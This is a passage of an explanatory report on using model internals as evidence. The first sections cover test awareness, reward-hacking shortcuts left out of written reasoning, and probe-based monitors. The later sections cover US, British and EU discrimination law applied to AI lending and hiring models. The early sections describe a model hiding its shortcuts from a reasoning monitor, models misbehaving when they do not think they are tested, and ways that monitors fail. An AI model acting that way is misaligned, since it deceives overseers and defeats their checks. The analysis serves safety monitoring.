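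If a model misbehaves more when its representation of being tested is suppressed, controls are needed to estimate how much of the increase is due to test awareness. For example, a model might misbehave in 2% of test scenarios normally and in 6% after a developer suppresses the representation. If suppressing unrelated directions of similar importance raises the rate to 5%, only one of the four extra percentage points is specific to test awareness. The other three come from disturbing the model, which could easily weaken the effects of its safety training.

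The size of the subtracted vector also matters, because a large one could push the activations far past the values they have in real use. A more realistic intervention would move the activations along the direction only as far as their average position in real conversations.

The direction may also represent something other than test awareness. Noël's experiments showed that directions for test awareness can depend heavily on the wording of the prompts used to find them. If the test prompts also contain more warnings about harm than ordinary prompts, the direction may partly represent harm. Suppressing it would then make the model more willing to help with misuse for reasons unrelated to tests.

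The developer could check for this by applying the same suppression to harmful requests written to look like real use. If the model already represents these requests as real, removing a representation of testing should change its answers little. A large increase in harmful answers would suggest that the direction contains something other than testing.

Matched pairs of tasks provide evidence without requiring the developer to find a direction for test awareness. The developer could give the model two versions of the same task, one with signs of a test, such as an obviously fictional company name, and one without. If the model behaves worse without those signs, they affect its decisions. The developer can then suppress the model's representation of test awareness. If the difference in behaviour disappears, that suggests the signs affect decisions through test awareness.

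### Shortcuts missing from the written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before answering, but this reasoning can omit factors that affected the answer, so examining their activations is still useful. In the loan and hiring studies discussed earlier, decisions depended on demographic cues that the reasoning never mentioned. Models can also fail to mention shortcuts, such as writing code that passes the visible tests without solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking.

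Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty meant for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. They give it as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model.

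During training, the frequency of words related to shortcuts fell by 61%, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. A rough calculation from these figures suggests that unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones would have fallen from about 89 to 80. Someone who counted mentions of shortcuts in the reasoning would have wrongly concluded that shortcuts were becoming rarer.

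Google also examined a comparable run in which it had hidden the reasoning, so the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run. This supports the explanation that the penalty taught the model to stop mentioning shortcuts, although the evidence comes from comparing two runs.

Even at the start of training, the model failed to mention roughly one in nine shortcuts. Written reasoning can be good evidence that a model used a piece of information, especially if changing that part of the reasoning also changes the answer. But a model can use information that its reasoning omits, so an omission is weak evidence that the model didn't use it.

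### Why a monitor need not be causal

A monitor only has to predict the behaviour its operator is worried about. Just as a falling barometer can predict a storm without causing it, a probe can predict a false answer even if the model never uses the direction the probe reads.

The truth probe on Gemma-2-9B separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly while the model was giving mostly wrong answers. A monitor could therefore flag cases where the model's answer differs from the probe's output. This would work equally well if the model used some other representation of truth to choose its answer, as long as the probe stayed accurate.

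Developers already use internal signals for this purpose. *Section 4b*, part of an online summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, describes an automated system that monitored the model during training. The system used sparse autoencoder features for concepts such as deception, reward hacking and test awareness. It flagged transcripts in which a feature's activity was in the top 1%, grouped them and filtered them for worrying behaviour. The features helped select the transcripts, which then provided evidence of what the model had done.

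A monitor can fail simply by raising too many false alarms. At its best layer, Davide and Collovà's probe flagged 18 of the 29 prompts on which Minerva had accepted a falsehood (62%), but also 4 of 20 prompts with true premises (20%). If Minerva accepted a falsehood on 100 of 10,000 prompts, a probe with these rates would catch 62 of them but also flag 1,980 of the others, so only about 3% of its flags would be correct. The samples are too small for the exact rates to be reliable, but a probe that looks fairly accurate can still be impractical when the problem is rare.

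A monitor can also fail when the inputs change. If a deception probe has learned to recognise the wording of instructions to lie, it may miss deception that arises without such instructions. Testing it on more examples of the same kind would not reveal this weakness. The developer needs examples that vary in task, wording and source of deception.

Further training can also make a probe unreliable. If a model's answers don't depend on the direction the probe reads, training can change or remove that direction without making the answers worse. The probe's score could then fall while the model goes on behaving badly. A direction the model uses is probably more closely tied to its behaviour, but training can still move the behaviour to a different pathway. In either case, developers should retest the probe whenever the model changes.

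The risk is greater if training rewards a model for triggering fewer warnings from a monitor. In Google's accidental run, such training made signs of shortcuts rarer in the model's written reasoning without reducing the shortcuts themselves. The same could happen with a probe, which is a reason to keep at least some monitors out of training and use them only for evaluation.

A monitor built from sparse autoencoder features can also fail because the autoencoder may not retain the signal the monitor needs. Tiwari and colleagues also tried their method on a probe for Qwen3-8B that detects code written only to pass visible tests. The activations rebuilt by the autoencoder preserved 26% of the probe's signal. Deleting 50 selected features changed 32.7% of the probe's classifications on the rebuilt activations but only 2.1% on the original ones. A monitor that relied on those features could therefore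 miss most of what the original probe detects.

A developer who wants to change a behaviour as well as detect it needs causal evidence. Removing the direction that a good monitor reads may stop the monitor from detecting the behaviour but leave the behaviour intact. Any attempt to remove deception from a model therefore needs a separate check of what the model does.

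## The intent standard: disparate treatment

A lender or employer whose model uses race has not necessarily broken the law. US law distinguishes disparate treatment (treating people differently because of a protected attribute) from disparate impact (neutral practices with unequal effects). Disparate treatment generally requires intent. Judges worked out what intent means in cases about people, so it is not obvious how the rules apply to a model.

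### The rules and where they come from

The constitutional rule applies only to governments. The Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment binds the states, and the Fifth Amendment places a similar duty on the federal government. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a verbal test for police recruits in Washington, DC, which Black applicants failed four times as often as White applicants. The Court held that an unequal effect does not violate the Constitution unless it reflects a racially discriminatory purpose.

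A discriminatory purpose requires more than knowing that a policy will harm a group. Massachusetts gave military veterans absolute priority for many public jobs, and over 98% of its veterans were men. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court examined 50 sample lists of eligible candidates. On every list, veterans with lower test scores had displaced at least one woman. The Court upheld the law even though legislators could easily foresee this effect. According to the Court's summary of the case, a discriminatory purpose means choosing a policy at least partly "because of" its harm to a group, not merely "in spite of" it.

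Officials rarely admit to such a purpose, so courts accept circumstantial evidence. *Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977), a case about a village that refused to rezone land for housing, lists the main kinds. They include the size of the unequal effect, the events leading up to the decision, departures from the usual procedure, and records of what officials said at the time. For a model, similar evidence might show why developers chose certain inputs, what they learned in testing, and whether they skipped a normal review to keep a model with a racial gap.

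Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids private employers from treating workers worse because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), which concerned workers fired for being gay or transgender, interprets "because of" as requiring but-for causation. An attribute is a but-for cause if the outcome would have been different without it. The test is to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". A decision can have several but-for causes, so an employer cannot escape liability by pointing to another one. *Comcast* (2020) requires the same kind of causation under Section 1981, an older statute on racial discrimination in contracts.

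Title VII also has a more lenient rule, added in 1991. A worker can win by proving that race was a "motivating factor", even if other factors also motivated the decision. An employer that proves it would have made the same decision anyway is still liable, but a court cannot award damages or order it to hire the person. This rule is part of Title VII, while mortgages fall mainly under the Fair Housing Act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, so evidence that is enough against an employer may not be enough against a lender.

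### Matching the tests to the rules

| Rule | Source | What a claimant must show | Most relevant evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory purpose | Fourteenth Amendment (states), Fifth Amendment (federal government) | Officials adopted the practice at least partly because of its effect on a group | Records of how and why they chose the model |
| But-for cause | Title VII, Section 1981 | The decision would have been different without the person's race | Decisions on matched pairs |
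| Motivating factor | Title VII | Race contributed to the decision, even if the outcome would have been the same | Scores on matched pairs, mediation |

Suppose an employer screens applicants with the toy model Used (*s* = 2*q* − *a*), where *q* now stands for qualifications. At *q* = 0.6, it rejects an applicant from group 1 but would accept the same applicant in group 0, so group membership is a but-for cause of the rejection. An applicant from group 1 with *q* = 0.2 scores −0.6, but would score only 0.4 in group 0, still below the cut-off of 0.5. Group membership lowered this applicant's score without changing the outcome. The motivating-factor rule addresses this situation, which an auditor who records only decisions would miss.

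Under either Title VII rule, the claimant must prove causation and also connect the model's behaviour to an intent to discriminate. Whether a model's learned penalty can satisfy the intent requirement is a separate question.

A probe provides only weak evidence, mainly of awareness. It shows that information about race was available in the activations, but the managers who bought the model may not have known that. If an auditor tells them, they become aware of it, but under *Feeney* even awareness of the consequences does not amount to purpose.

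Mediation can help explain why a name changes a decision. If most of the effect passes through a representation of race that the auditor has validated with several kinds of cue, the employer will find it harder to argue that the model was responding to something else. But claimants do not have to identify the component responsible. An employer using Backed up could truthfully report that deleting *a* changes no decisions, but that would not be a defence. The legal question is whether the applicant's race made a difference, and it still did through the second copy.

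Steering activations far beyond their natural range, as in the mortgage study, is weak evidence under any of these rules, because no real applicant produces such activations.

### Whose intent counts

The intent might belong to the developer who trained the model, the company that uses it or, more controversially, the model itself. Xiang and Raji (2019), in *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions*, reject the last option, arguing that intent is inherently human. They also doubt that disparate treatment is a relevant concept for the non-human parts of a system.

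In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) also focus on people. They distinguish the "screener", which scores applicants, from the "trainer", the procedure that produces the screener from data. People choose the outcome that the trainer optimises, the inputs and the training sample, and any of these choices can be discriminatory. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore want companies to keep the training data and a record of these choices. They also see an advantage over human decisions, since an investigator can change one feature of an application and rerun the screener. An investigator can't do that with a manager, who may lie about their reasons or not know them.

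The law professor Pauline Kim (2022), in *Race-Aware Algorithms*, thinks this kind of experiment answers the wrong question. She argues that because an algorithm has no agency, courts should ask what would have happened if the designer had not chosen to take race into account, rather than try to find causation by "looking inside the machine". If she is right, activations matter to disparate treatment mostly as evidence of what the designers did.

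Kim's approach suits the cases she has in mind, in which a designer considers race to reduce bias. It is less helpful when a model learns a racial penalty on its own. Suppose an employer trains a model on its past hiring decisions, and the model learns to mark down Black applicants. No designer decided to use race, so we cannot ask what would have happened without that decision. The rejected applicants might have to rely on disparate impact, although the model treats them as a prejudiced manager would.

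Others think that systematic treatment by inferred race is enough for disparate treatment. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, consider the case where race *z* can be computed exactly from the other features *x*, so that *z* = *g*(*x*). Any rule *f*(*x*, *z*) that uses race is then identical to the rule *f*(*x*, *g*(*x*)), which takes only *x* as input. They argue that the second rule should be "no less legally suspect" than the first.

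*Are Two Heads the Same as One?* (Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues, 2022) supports this view with *Troupe v. May Department Stores* (1994), in which a federal appeals court discussed how to prove discrimination without a confession. One way is to show that an employer systematically treated similar employees outside the protected group better. But that pattern counts as evidence of the employer's intent. When a manager repeatedly favours White applicants over equally qualified Black ones, intent is a natural explanation. A model may have learned the pattern from its training data without anyone intending it, so the inference is weaker.

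*Feeney* suggests another argument. Before asking about purpose, the Court asked whether the law was covertly based on sex, and it noted that racial classifications are presumptively invalid whatever their motivation. A claimant could argue that a public agency whose model sorts people by inferred race is using a covert racial classification. It is unclear whether this would succeed if no official knew about the sorting. Kim points out that the Supreme Court has never clearly defined a racial classification.

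Attributing intentions to the model would not resolve much, though Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, sees no philosophical bar to it. Applicants would still have to sue a person or a company, so the important question is when a company is responsible for how its model treats people. An employer is usually responsible for a manager who rejects applicants because of their race, even if nobody more senior knew. There is a good case for applying the same principle to a model that replaces the manager, but that would extend the existing rules.

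### Direct discrimination in Britain and the EU

British and EU law avoid part of this problem because direct discrimination, the nearest equivalent of disparate treatment, does not require an intent to discriminate. Great Britain's Equality Act 2010 defines it as treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic. The EU's Race Equality Directive (2000) defines it as treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation on grounds of racial or ethnic origin.

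*James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990) illustrates the difference. The council gave free swimming to people who had reached the state pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. Mr James and his wife were both 61, so he had to pay and she did not. The council only wanted to help pensioners, but the House of Lords held that it had directly discriminated, because Mr James would have swum free if he had been a woman.

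The pension rule and the Massachusetts preference for veterans both used criteria that did not mention sex. But pension status matched sex exactly for people aged 60 to 64, while many men in Massachusetts were not veterans. A model's criteria are more likely to resemble veteran status, since most features predict race or sex imperfectly. For criteria like these, British courts look at why the decision-maker acted, including unconscious reasons, so it is again difficult to find the model's reasons. Matched pairs are still more useful to a claimant in Britain than in the United States, because a British claimant who proves that a protected characteristic caused the treatment does not also have to prove a discriminatory purpose.

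### Networks trained to select groups equally

Developers sometimes try to prevent discrimination by training a model to select every group at the same rate, a goal called demographic parity. Training uses the protected attribute, but the finished model does not receive it as an input, so many researchers assumed that this approach avoids disparate treatment. Lohaus and colleagues tested whether such models infer the attribute instead.

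The researchers used photographs of celebrities labelled with attributes such as "smiling", "young", "male" and "attractive". They formed 72 pairs from nine attributes, each with one attribute to predict and another to protect. For each pair, they trained image networks with a penalty on unequal selection rates, set at 12 different strengths. They then fitted a linear probe to each network's last layer to predict the protected attribute. The probe tended to become more accurate as the penalty increased in 71 of the 72 pairs, and the trend was statistically significant in 62. In networks that predicted attractiveness, the probe's accuracy for sex rose by more than eight percentage points, to 98%.

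If women are labelled attractive more often than men, a network can equalise the rates at which it predicts "attractive" by ignoring every feature that differs between the sexes, but this makes its predictions much worse. It loses less accuracy by keeping those features and raising men's scores, which requires detecting who is a man. Lipton and colleagues proved that the most accurate way to meet a limit on the gap in selection rates is to use a separate cut-off for each group.

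A successful probe does not show that the networks use sex in this way, so Lohaus and colleagues built a network that openly does. It has two output units, or heads, which read the same last layer. One head, *f*, predicts attractiveness. The other, *g*, predicts sex and gives a value close to 0 or 1. After training, the researchers combined them:

*F*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) + *c*₁*g*(*x*) + *c*₂

The network selects a person when *F* is above 0. Suppose *c*₁ is 1 and *c*₂ is −0.5. Someone with *g* = 0 then needs *f* to exceed 0.5, while someone with *g* = 1 needs it to exceed only −0.5. If both have *f* = 0.2, the network rejects the first and selects the second because of their inferred sex.

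Each head is a weighted sum of the same activations, so their combination is also a weighted sum. The researchers could therefore merge them into a single head:

*F*(*x*) = (*w*_f + *c*₁*w*_g)·*z*(*x*) + constant

Here *z*(*x*) is the last layer, and *w*_f and *w*_g are the two heads' weights. The merged network has the same architecture as an ordinary one, so someone who looked only at its design would not see that it adjusts scores by sex.

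Next, they chose *c*₁ and *c*₂ so that this network reproduced the decisions of the networks trained with the penalty. Its decisions matched those of a penalised network about as well as two penalised networks trained from different random starting points matched each other. Conversely, subtracting a multiple of *g* from a penalised network recovered the decisions of an ordinary network about as well as retraining one would.

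Finally, for each person, the researchers replaced the output of *g* with the typical value for the other sex and left *f* unchanged. In the approximation of the fairest networks, this replacement changed about 30% of decisions. Retraining a network from a new starting point changed about 7%. With a different method, which relabels some of the training data, the replacement changed up to 35%. For predicting smiles, the penalty had barely reduced the gap between groups, and the replacement changed few decisions. The researchers could not tell whether that network treated people differently.

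The 30% comes from an approximation that matches the networks' decisions. Two models can make the same decisions in different ways, so the figure may not hold for the networks themselves. Projecting out the direction for sex in the penalised networks would be a more direct test.

More importantly, *f* was trained on the original labels and may already lower men's scores. Suppose it subtracts 1 from every man's score and the correction adds 1 back. The combined network then treats similar men and women alike, as Cancelled does. Changing only the output of *g* removes the correction but leaves the subtraction, which can reverse many decisions. The experiment therefore measures how many decisions depend on the correction, not how many people would be treated differently if they were of the other sex, because changing a person's sex would also change the output of *f*.

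### From equal rates to unequal treatment

Lohaus and colleagues build a legal argument on these experiments in three steps:

1. Disparate treatment can rest on an inferred attribute. It makes no difference whether an employer reads an applicant's sex on a form or infers it from a photograph.
2. The two-headed network treats people differently by construction. It gives each sex its own cut-off, and since 1991 Title VII has forbidden different cut-offs by race or sex on employment-related tests, even for affirmative action.
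3. Networks trained for equal selection rates make nearly the same decisions. Courts can infer disparate treatment from systematic behaviour, so these networks commit it too.

They conclude that such methods are probably unlawful in many US settings and call for legal reform to permit them. They limit this conclusion to some methods and datasets, and exclude techniques that try to remove the attribute from the activations entirely.

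The first step is persuasive, although one of their examples is weaker than they suggest. They cite *Hunt v. Cromartie* (1999), a dispute over voting districts, as a case where the plaintiffs proved that location was a proxy for race. But the Supreme Court sent the question of motive back for trial, and in 2001 it ruled for the state.

The third step depends on who counts as similarly situated. If the score *f* is a fair measure of merit, two people with the same *f* deserve the same decision, and a correction for sex treats one of them worse. If *f* comes from biased data, a man and a woman with the same *f* may not be equally qualified, and the correction may make their treatment equal. Lohaus and colleagues recognise this defence but expect it to work only in very narrow circumstances. The defence is especially relevant to their main example, because attractiveness ratings don't measure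 anything an employer could normally call merit.

### When taking account of race is lawful

Kim agrees that adjusting scores to produce proportional outcomes is probably unlawful. But she argues that developers can consider race in many other ways without discriminating against anyone, so courts should not presume that every race-conscious step needs special justification as affirmative action.

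Employers already do this lawfully. In *Duffy v. Wolle*, an employer advertised a job nationally to attract a more diverse group of applicants, and a man who had wanted the job sued when a woman got it. A federal appeals court found no discrimination. The man had faced more competition, but the employer had still chosen based on qualifications.

Kim applies the same reasoning to models. Suppose developers discover that supervisors gave Black employees lower ratings than equally productive colleagues. They would need to look at race to notice this, but removing the ratings from the training data does not discriminate against White applicants, who have no right to benefit from biased ratings. In her view, collecting more data on a group that the training set underrepresents does not discriminate either.

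Changing what a model predicts can also reduce bias. One health-care algorithm used patients' past spending to measure their medical need. Black patients spent less on care than equally sick White patients, so they had to be sicker to receive the same score. Predicting chronic conditions instead greatly reduced the disparity. Developers making this change would have race in mind, but the new model would not score any patient by race.

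Kim even sees a role for race when a model makes its predictions. Suppose unstable housing predicts reoffending among White defendants but much less so among Black defendants. A model that ignores race has to give housing the same weight for everyone, which would exaggerate the risk for Black defendants. Including race could correct that weight, and the effect on each person would depend on their housing as well as their race.

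This last argument is harder to reconcile with but-for cause. If changing only the recorded race of a defendant with unstable housing changes the decision, race seems to have made a difference. Kim replies that there is no single correct model to compare with. Developers choose among many datasets and methods, and equally good models can disagree about the same person. Removing one individual from the training data can change the outcome for somebody else. Suppose 60 of 100 reasonable models would accept an applicant if they ignored race, and 50 would if they considered it. Considering race lowers her chances, but nobody can tell whether she would otherwise have been accepted.

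Lohaus and colleagues partly answer this by comparing a correction's effects with those of retraining. Retraining can change an individual's result by chance, so they look for effects on the whole population that are larger than retraining produces. If a correction changes 30% of decisions and retraining changes 7%, a court might not be able to identify every person the correction affected, but chance would be a poor explanation for the overall effect. The comparison does not establish which model represents fair treatment.

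Kim wrote before the Supreme Court ended race-conscious university admissions in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023). Two of the precedents she discusses had allowed universities to consider race as one factor among many. Her distinction between recruiting widely and selecting by race does not depend on those precedents, but her argument for using race at prediction time now looks riskier.

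### Proxies

A model can disadvantage a group without representing race at all. It may use a proxy, such as a postcode. People often talk about "proxy discrimination" as if its meaning were obvious, but Tschantz found several definitions in earlier work and broke them down into seven elements. They would apply to postcodes in a lending model as follows:

| Element | What it means here |
|---|---|
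| Capacity | Postcodes predict race |
| Use | Postcodes influence decisions |
| Target unused | The model does not use race itself |
| Impact | Approval rates differ by race |
| Consequential use | Using postcodes causes that difference |
| Capacity-induced use | The model uses postcodes because they predict race |
| Substitution | The model uses postcodes because it cannot use race |

Capacity alone is very common, since almost any feature has some correlation with race. Even capacity and use together can be innocent. Tschantz gives the example of a test for the sickle-cell gene. The result is correlated with race, and a model that predicts sickle-cell anaemia certainly uses it. But the result matters because the gene causes the disease, so it would be odd to call the test a proxy for race.

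"Use" has competing definitions. Under one, a model uses a proxy if changing the proxy can change the output while the other features stay fixed. Under another, the features that depend on the proxy change along with it. If the proxy also changes a second feature that offsets it, much as *b* offsets *a* in Cancelled, the model uses the proxy under the first definition but not the second. The second is usually better for auditing real decisions.

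Tschantz also describes a test for substitution. The auditor trains one model with access to race and another without it, then compares how much weight each gives to postcodes. If the weight is lower when race is available, postcodes were probably standing in for race. But some training methods spread weight over every useful feature. One such method gives two identical features a weight of 0.5 each, but gives either one a weight of 1 if the other is missing. Under this test, each feature would appear to be a proxy for the other.

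The first four elements describe what the model does and which groups it affects. Intent concerns why the model uses the proxy. An employer who picks postcodes to exclude Black applicants commits disparate treatment, even if the model never receives their race. If a standard training method selects postcodes because they improve accuracy, many legal scholars would consider this disparate impact.

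Lipton and colleagues show that a proxy can also harm some members of the group a developer wants to help. They simulated an employer that had hired only on work experience, which men had more of on average. They then trained a model to hire men and women at similar rates without using sex as an input. The model used hair length as a proxy for sex, though it was irrelevant to the job. As a result, it rejected some short-haired women whom a model trained without that goal would have hired, and hired some long-haired men whom that model would have rejected.

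Courts have no fixed rule for identifying a proxy. According to *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, an article in the *California Law Review*, judges have accepted location and ancestry as proxies for race but rejected pending criminal charges and hairstyles closely associated with Black people. Strength of correlation cannot explain these choices. The article argues that the choices are political and moral judgements, and that developers now make similar ones whenever they decide which inputs to delete.

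In *Feeney*, the Court wrote that if nothing neutral could plausibly explain a law's unequal effect, the effect itself would signal that the law was not neutral. An auditor could apply this to a model by checking whether the suspected proxy still predicts repayment among applicants of the same race. If it does not, the lender will struggle to find a neutral explanation for using it.

### Whether race can be varied on its own

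Matched pairs and but-for cause both assume that race can vary while everything else stays fixed. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, argue that this assumption is often confused. They discuss experiments on human decision-makers in which researchers change a name and treat the result as the effect of perceiving race. In their view, perceiving a person's race partly determines what people take the other facts about that person to be, so race is not perceived separately from those facts.

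They illustrate this with an imaginary society that believes in witches. A researcher shows people a woman who waves a stick and moves her lips. In one version she has a pointed hat and warts, and in the other she does not. The audience sees a witch casting a spell in the first version and a woman talking to herself in the second, so the behaviour they perceive has changed, even though the researcher may think that only the woman's status has.

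Names on resumes raise the same difficulty. Studies have found that names typical of Black Americans lead people to make assumptions about social class and criminal records. A researcher who controls for those assumptions has to explain why they are not part of perceiving someone as Black. If they are part of it, controlling for them removes some of the effect the experiment was supposed to measure. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann do not reject such experiments, but they want researchers to state what they think race is and which differences in treatment they consider unjust.

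The objection applies more to the measurement's label than to the measurement itself. Replacing one name with another in a model's input is a precise change with a precise effect on the output, but it is uncertain whether to call that effect racial. Suppose swapping names changes the acceptance rate by 5 percentage points, but only by 2 when the resumes also make clear that both applicants come from middle-class families. One auditor might report a racial effect of 5 points, while another might attribute 2 points to race and 3 to class.

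For disparate treatment, the larger figure is often closer to the legal question. In *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), an employer required women to pay more into a pension fund because women live longer on average. The Supreme Court held that this violated Title VII, even though the generalisation was true. By the same reasoning, a model that infers that an applicant is poor because they are Black, and then penalises poverty, treats that applicant differently because of race.

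The smaller figure would be more appropriate if the chosen names suggested poverty regardless of race. An auditor can test this by adding names that are typical of White Americans but suggest a similar class. If those names lower the acceptance rate just as much, the model is probably responding to class. If they do not, the assumption about poverty depends on the applicant's apparent race, and subtracting its effect would understate the difference in treatment.

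## The effect standard: disparate impact

An applicant who cannot prove intentional discrimination may still have a disparate-impact claim, which is based on a practice's unequal results. Since 2025 the US government has tried to end these claims wherever it can, but several of the laws that allow them remain in force.

### The three steps

The doctrine began with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). A power company required a high school diploma and passing scores on standardised tests for its better jobs. The requirements excluded Black workers far more often than White workers, and the company could not show that they were significantly related to job performance. The Supreme Court held that Title VII forbids such requirements even if the employer does not intend to discriminate.

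As Banks, Charles and colleagues (2026) recount in *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World*, the Court weakened these claims in 1989, and Congress responded in 1991 by writing the doctrine into Title VII. A case now has three steps:

1. The claimant identifies a particular employment practice and shows that it causes a disparity between groups.
2. The employer can defend the practice by proving that it is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
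3. The claimant can still win by identifying an alternative that meets the employer's needs with less disparity, if the employer refuses to adopt it.

If the practice is a hiring model, the employer might show that the model's scores predict job performance. The claimant might then propose a version that omits one of the inputs but predicts performance equally well.

### The four-fifths rule

The usual rule of thumb for the first step comes from guidelines that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, adopted with other federal agencies in 1978. Under these guidelines, the agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. Suppose a model selects 100 of 200 applicants from group 0 (50%) and 35 of 100 from group 1 (35%). The ratio is 35 / 50 = 0.7, below the 0.8 threshold.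 If the model had selected 40 applicants from group 1, the ratio would have been exactly 0.8.

The ratio does not account for sample size. If each group has 10 applicants and the model selects five from the first and three from the second, the ratio is 0.6, but selecting one more from the second group would raise it to 0.8. With 10,000 applicants in each group, selection rates of 50% and 42% give a ratio of 0.84, which meets the threshold even though the gap is 800 people and about 11 times its standard error. Courts therefore also consider statistical significance.

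The result also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. If a lender approves 98% of group 0 and 92% of group 1, the ratio of approval rates is 0.94, but the lender rejects group 1 four times as often. When selection rates are very low, a small gap can produce a low ratio. Rates of 2% and 1% differ by one percentage point but give a ratio of 0.5.

Meeting the threshold does not show that a model ignores a protected attribute. Wang, Shen and Thaler found a 13% advantage for women in hiring models. This corresponds to a ratio of 1 / 1.13 = 0.88, so the difference in treatment would pass.

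A matched-pair test cannot establish equal impact. Tripathy and Buckmann's mortgage model had an approval-rate ratio of 0.995 on matched applications, but it could still approve the groups at very different rates if a lender's real applicants differed by group in income or credit score.

### A neutral model that fails and a race-conscious one that passes

This example uses two hiring models. Qualifications, *q*, are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in group 0 and from 0 to 0.8 in group 1. The variable *g* is 1 for members of group 1 and 0 for everyone else.

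| Model | Selects an applicant if | Group 0 selected | Group 1 selected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | *q* > 0.5 | 50% | 37.5% | 0.75 |
| Adjusted | *q* + 0.1*g* > 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 1 |

Neutral has no representation of group membership separate from *q*, but it fails the four-fifths rule, so the employer would probably have to justify using it. Adjusted gives everyone in group 1 a bonus and passes the rule perfectly. It could still expose the employer to a claim of disparate treatment, because it rejects an applicant from group 0 with *q* = 0.45 and accepts an equally qualified one from group 1. Lohaus and colleagues raised the same problem about networks trained to select from each group at the same rate.

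Even Neutral carries some information about the group. If the groups are the same size, the best possible probe could identify an applicant's group from *q* alone 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Any model with unequal selection rates carries some of this information, because its decisions are correlated with group membership. A successful probe therefore adds nothing to the evidence of a disparity.

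Whether Neutral is lawful depends on the second and third steps. If *q* predicts performance well and no alternative does so with less disparity, the employer should win. If *q* partly measures something irrelevant, such as how an applicant formats a resume, a claimant could propose a model without it.

A very accurate model can also produce a large disparity. Suppose that 60 of 100 applicants in group 0 would repay a loan, and 40 of 100 in group 1. A lender that predicted repayment perfectly would approve those people, giving an approval-rate ratio of 0.67. To approve 50 from each group, it would have to reject 10 people in group 0 who would have repaid and approve 10 in group 1 who would default. It would then reject 17% of the applicants in group 0 who would have repaid and none of those in group 1, so equalizing approval rates would make error rates unequal.

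Banks and colleagues argue that the doctrine offers little guidance on such choices. In the civil rights era, removing an arbitrary barrier often made decisions both fairer and more accurate. As models improve, they may detect more of the real differences that past discrimination helped create, and fairness and accuracy may then conflict. But the conflict is not inevitable. Banks and colleagues cite a study of public-policy models that found the trade-off could be negligible in practice.

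### What the federal government has withdrawn

On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which makes it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". It directs agencies to reconsider pending cases and explore whether federal law could override state protections. A president can decide how agencies enforce a statute but cannot repeal it.

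In September 2025 the EEOC told its staff to close all disparate-impact investigations. One concerned Leah Cross, a former Amazon driver who alleged that delivery quotas left no time for bathroom breaks and so harmed women more than men. She sued the EEOC, but a federal judge ruled in November that she had no standing to challenge its decision. Maatman, Brown and Underwood point out in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that workers can still sue their employers directly. In December the Department of Justice withdrew its disparate-impact rule for organisations that receive federal funds.

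The biggest change to lending law came from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), whose Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Since 1977 the regulation had recognised an "effects test" based on *Griggs*. On 22 April 2026, the CFPB published a final rule in the Federal Register, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), that replaced this language with a statement that the Act does not provide for the test. Under the new wording, which took effect on 21 July 2026, neutral criteria break the law only if they act as proxies "designed or applied with the intention" of helping or harming people because of a protected characteristic.

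The CFPB's main argument is about the text of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under laws that refer to the consequences of an action, such as Title VII, which covers practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act only forbids creditors to discriminate "on the basis of" race and other characteristics. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, replies in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that the same phrase appears in *Griggs* and that, according to a Senate report, courts could consider the effects of a creditor's practices.

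The most awkward precedent for the CFPB is *Inclusive Communities* (2015), in which the Supreme Court held that a part of the Fair Housing Act on real-estate lending allows disparate-impact claims, although that part contains no language about effects. The CFPB attributes this ruling to related provisions that have no counterpart in the credit law. Courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of a statute, so they will have to decide for themselves whether that distinction is good enough.

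In May 2026 the National Fair Housing Alliance asked a federal court in Washington, DC, to strike down the rule. The Alliance argues that the rule contradicts the Act and that the CFPB did not respond properly to public comments, most of which opposed the change. According to NCLC, the suit did not ask the court to block the rule temporarily.

The Department of Justice's Office of Legal Counsel went further in two opinions issued in June. In one, it agreed with the CFPB about credit. In the other, it concluded that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional because they pressure employers to make decisions based on race. This reasoning probably extends to the four-fifths rule. The opinions do not bind courts, and they cannot undo *Griggs* or the 1991 statute.

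### What survives

| Decision | Main federal law | Position on disparate impact |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, by race or sex | Title VII | The statute allows it, and workers can sue |
| Hiring, by age | Age Discrimination in Employment Act | Workers can sue, but courts disagree about job applicants |
| Mortgages and housing | Fair Housing Act | The Supreme Court allowed it in 2015 |
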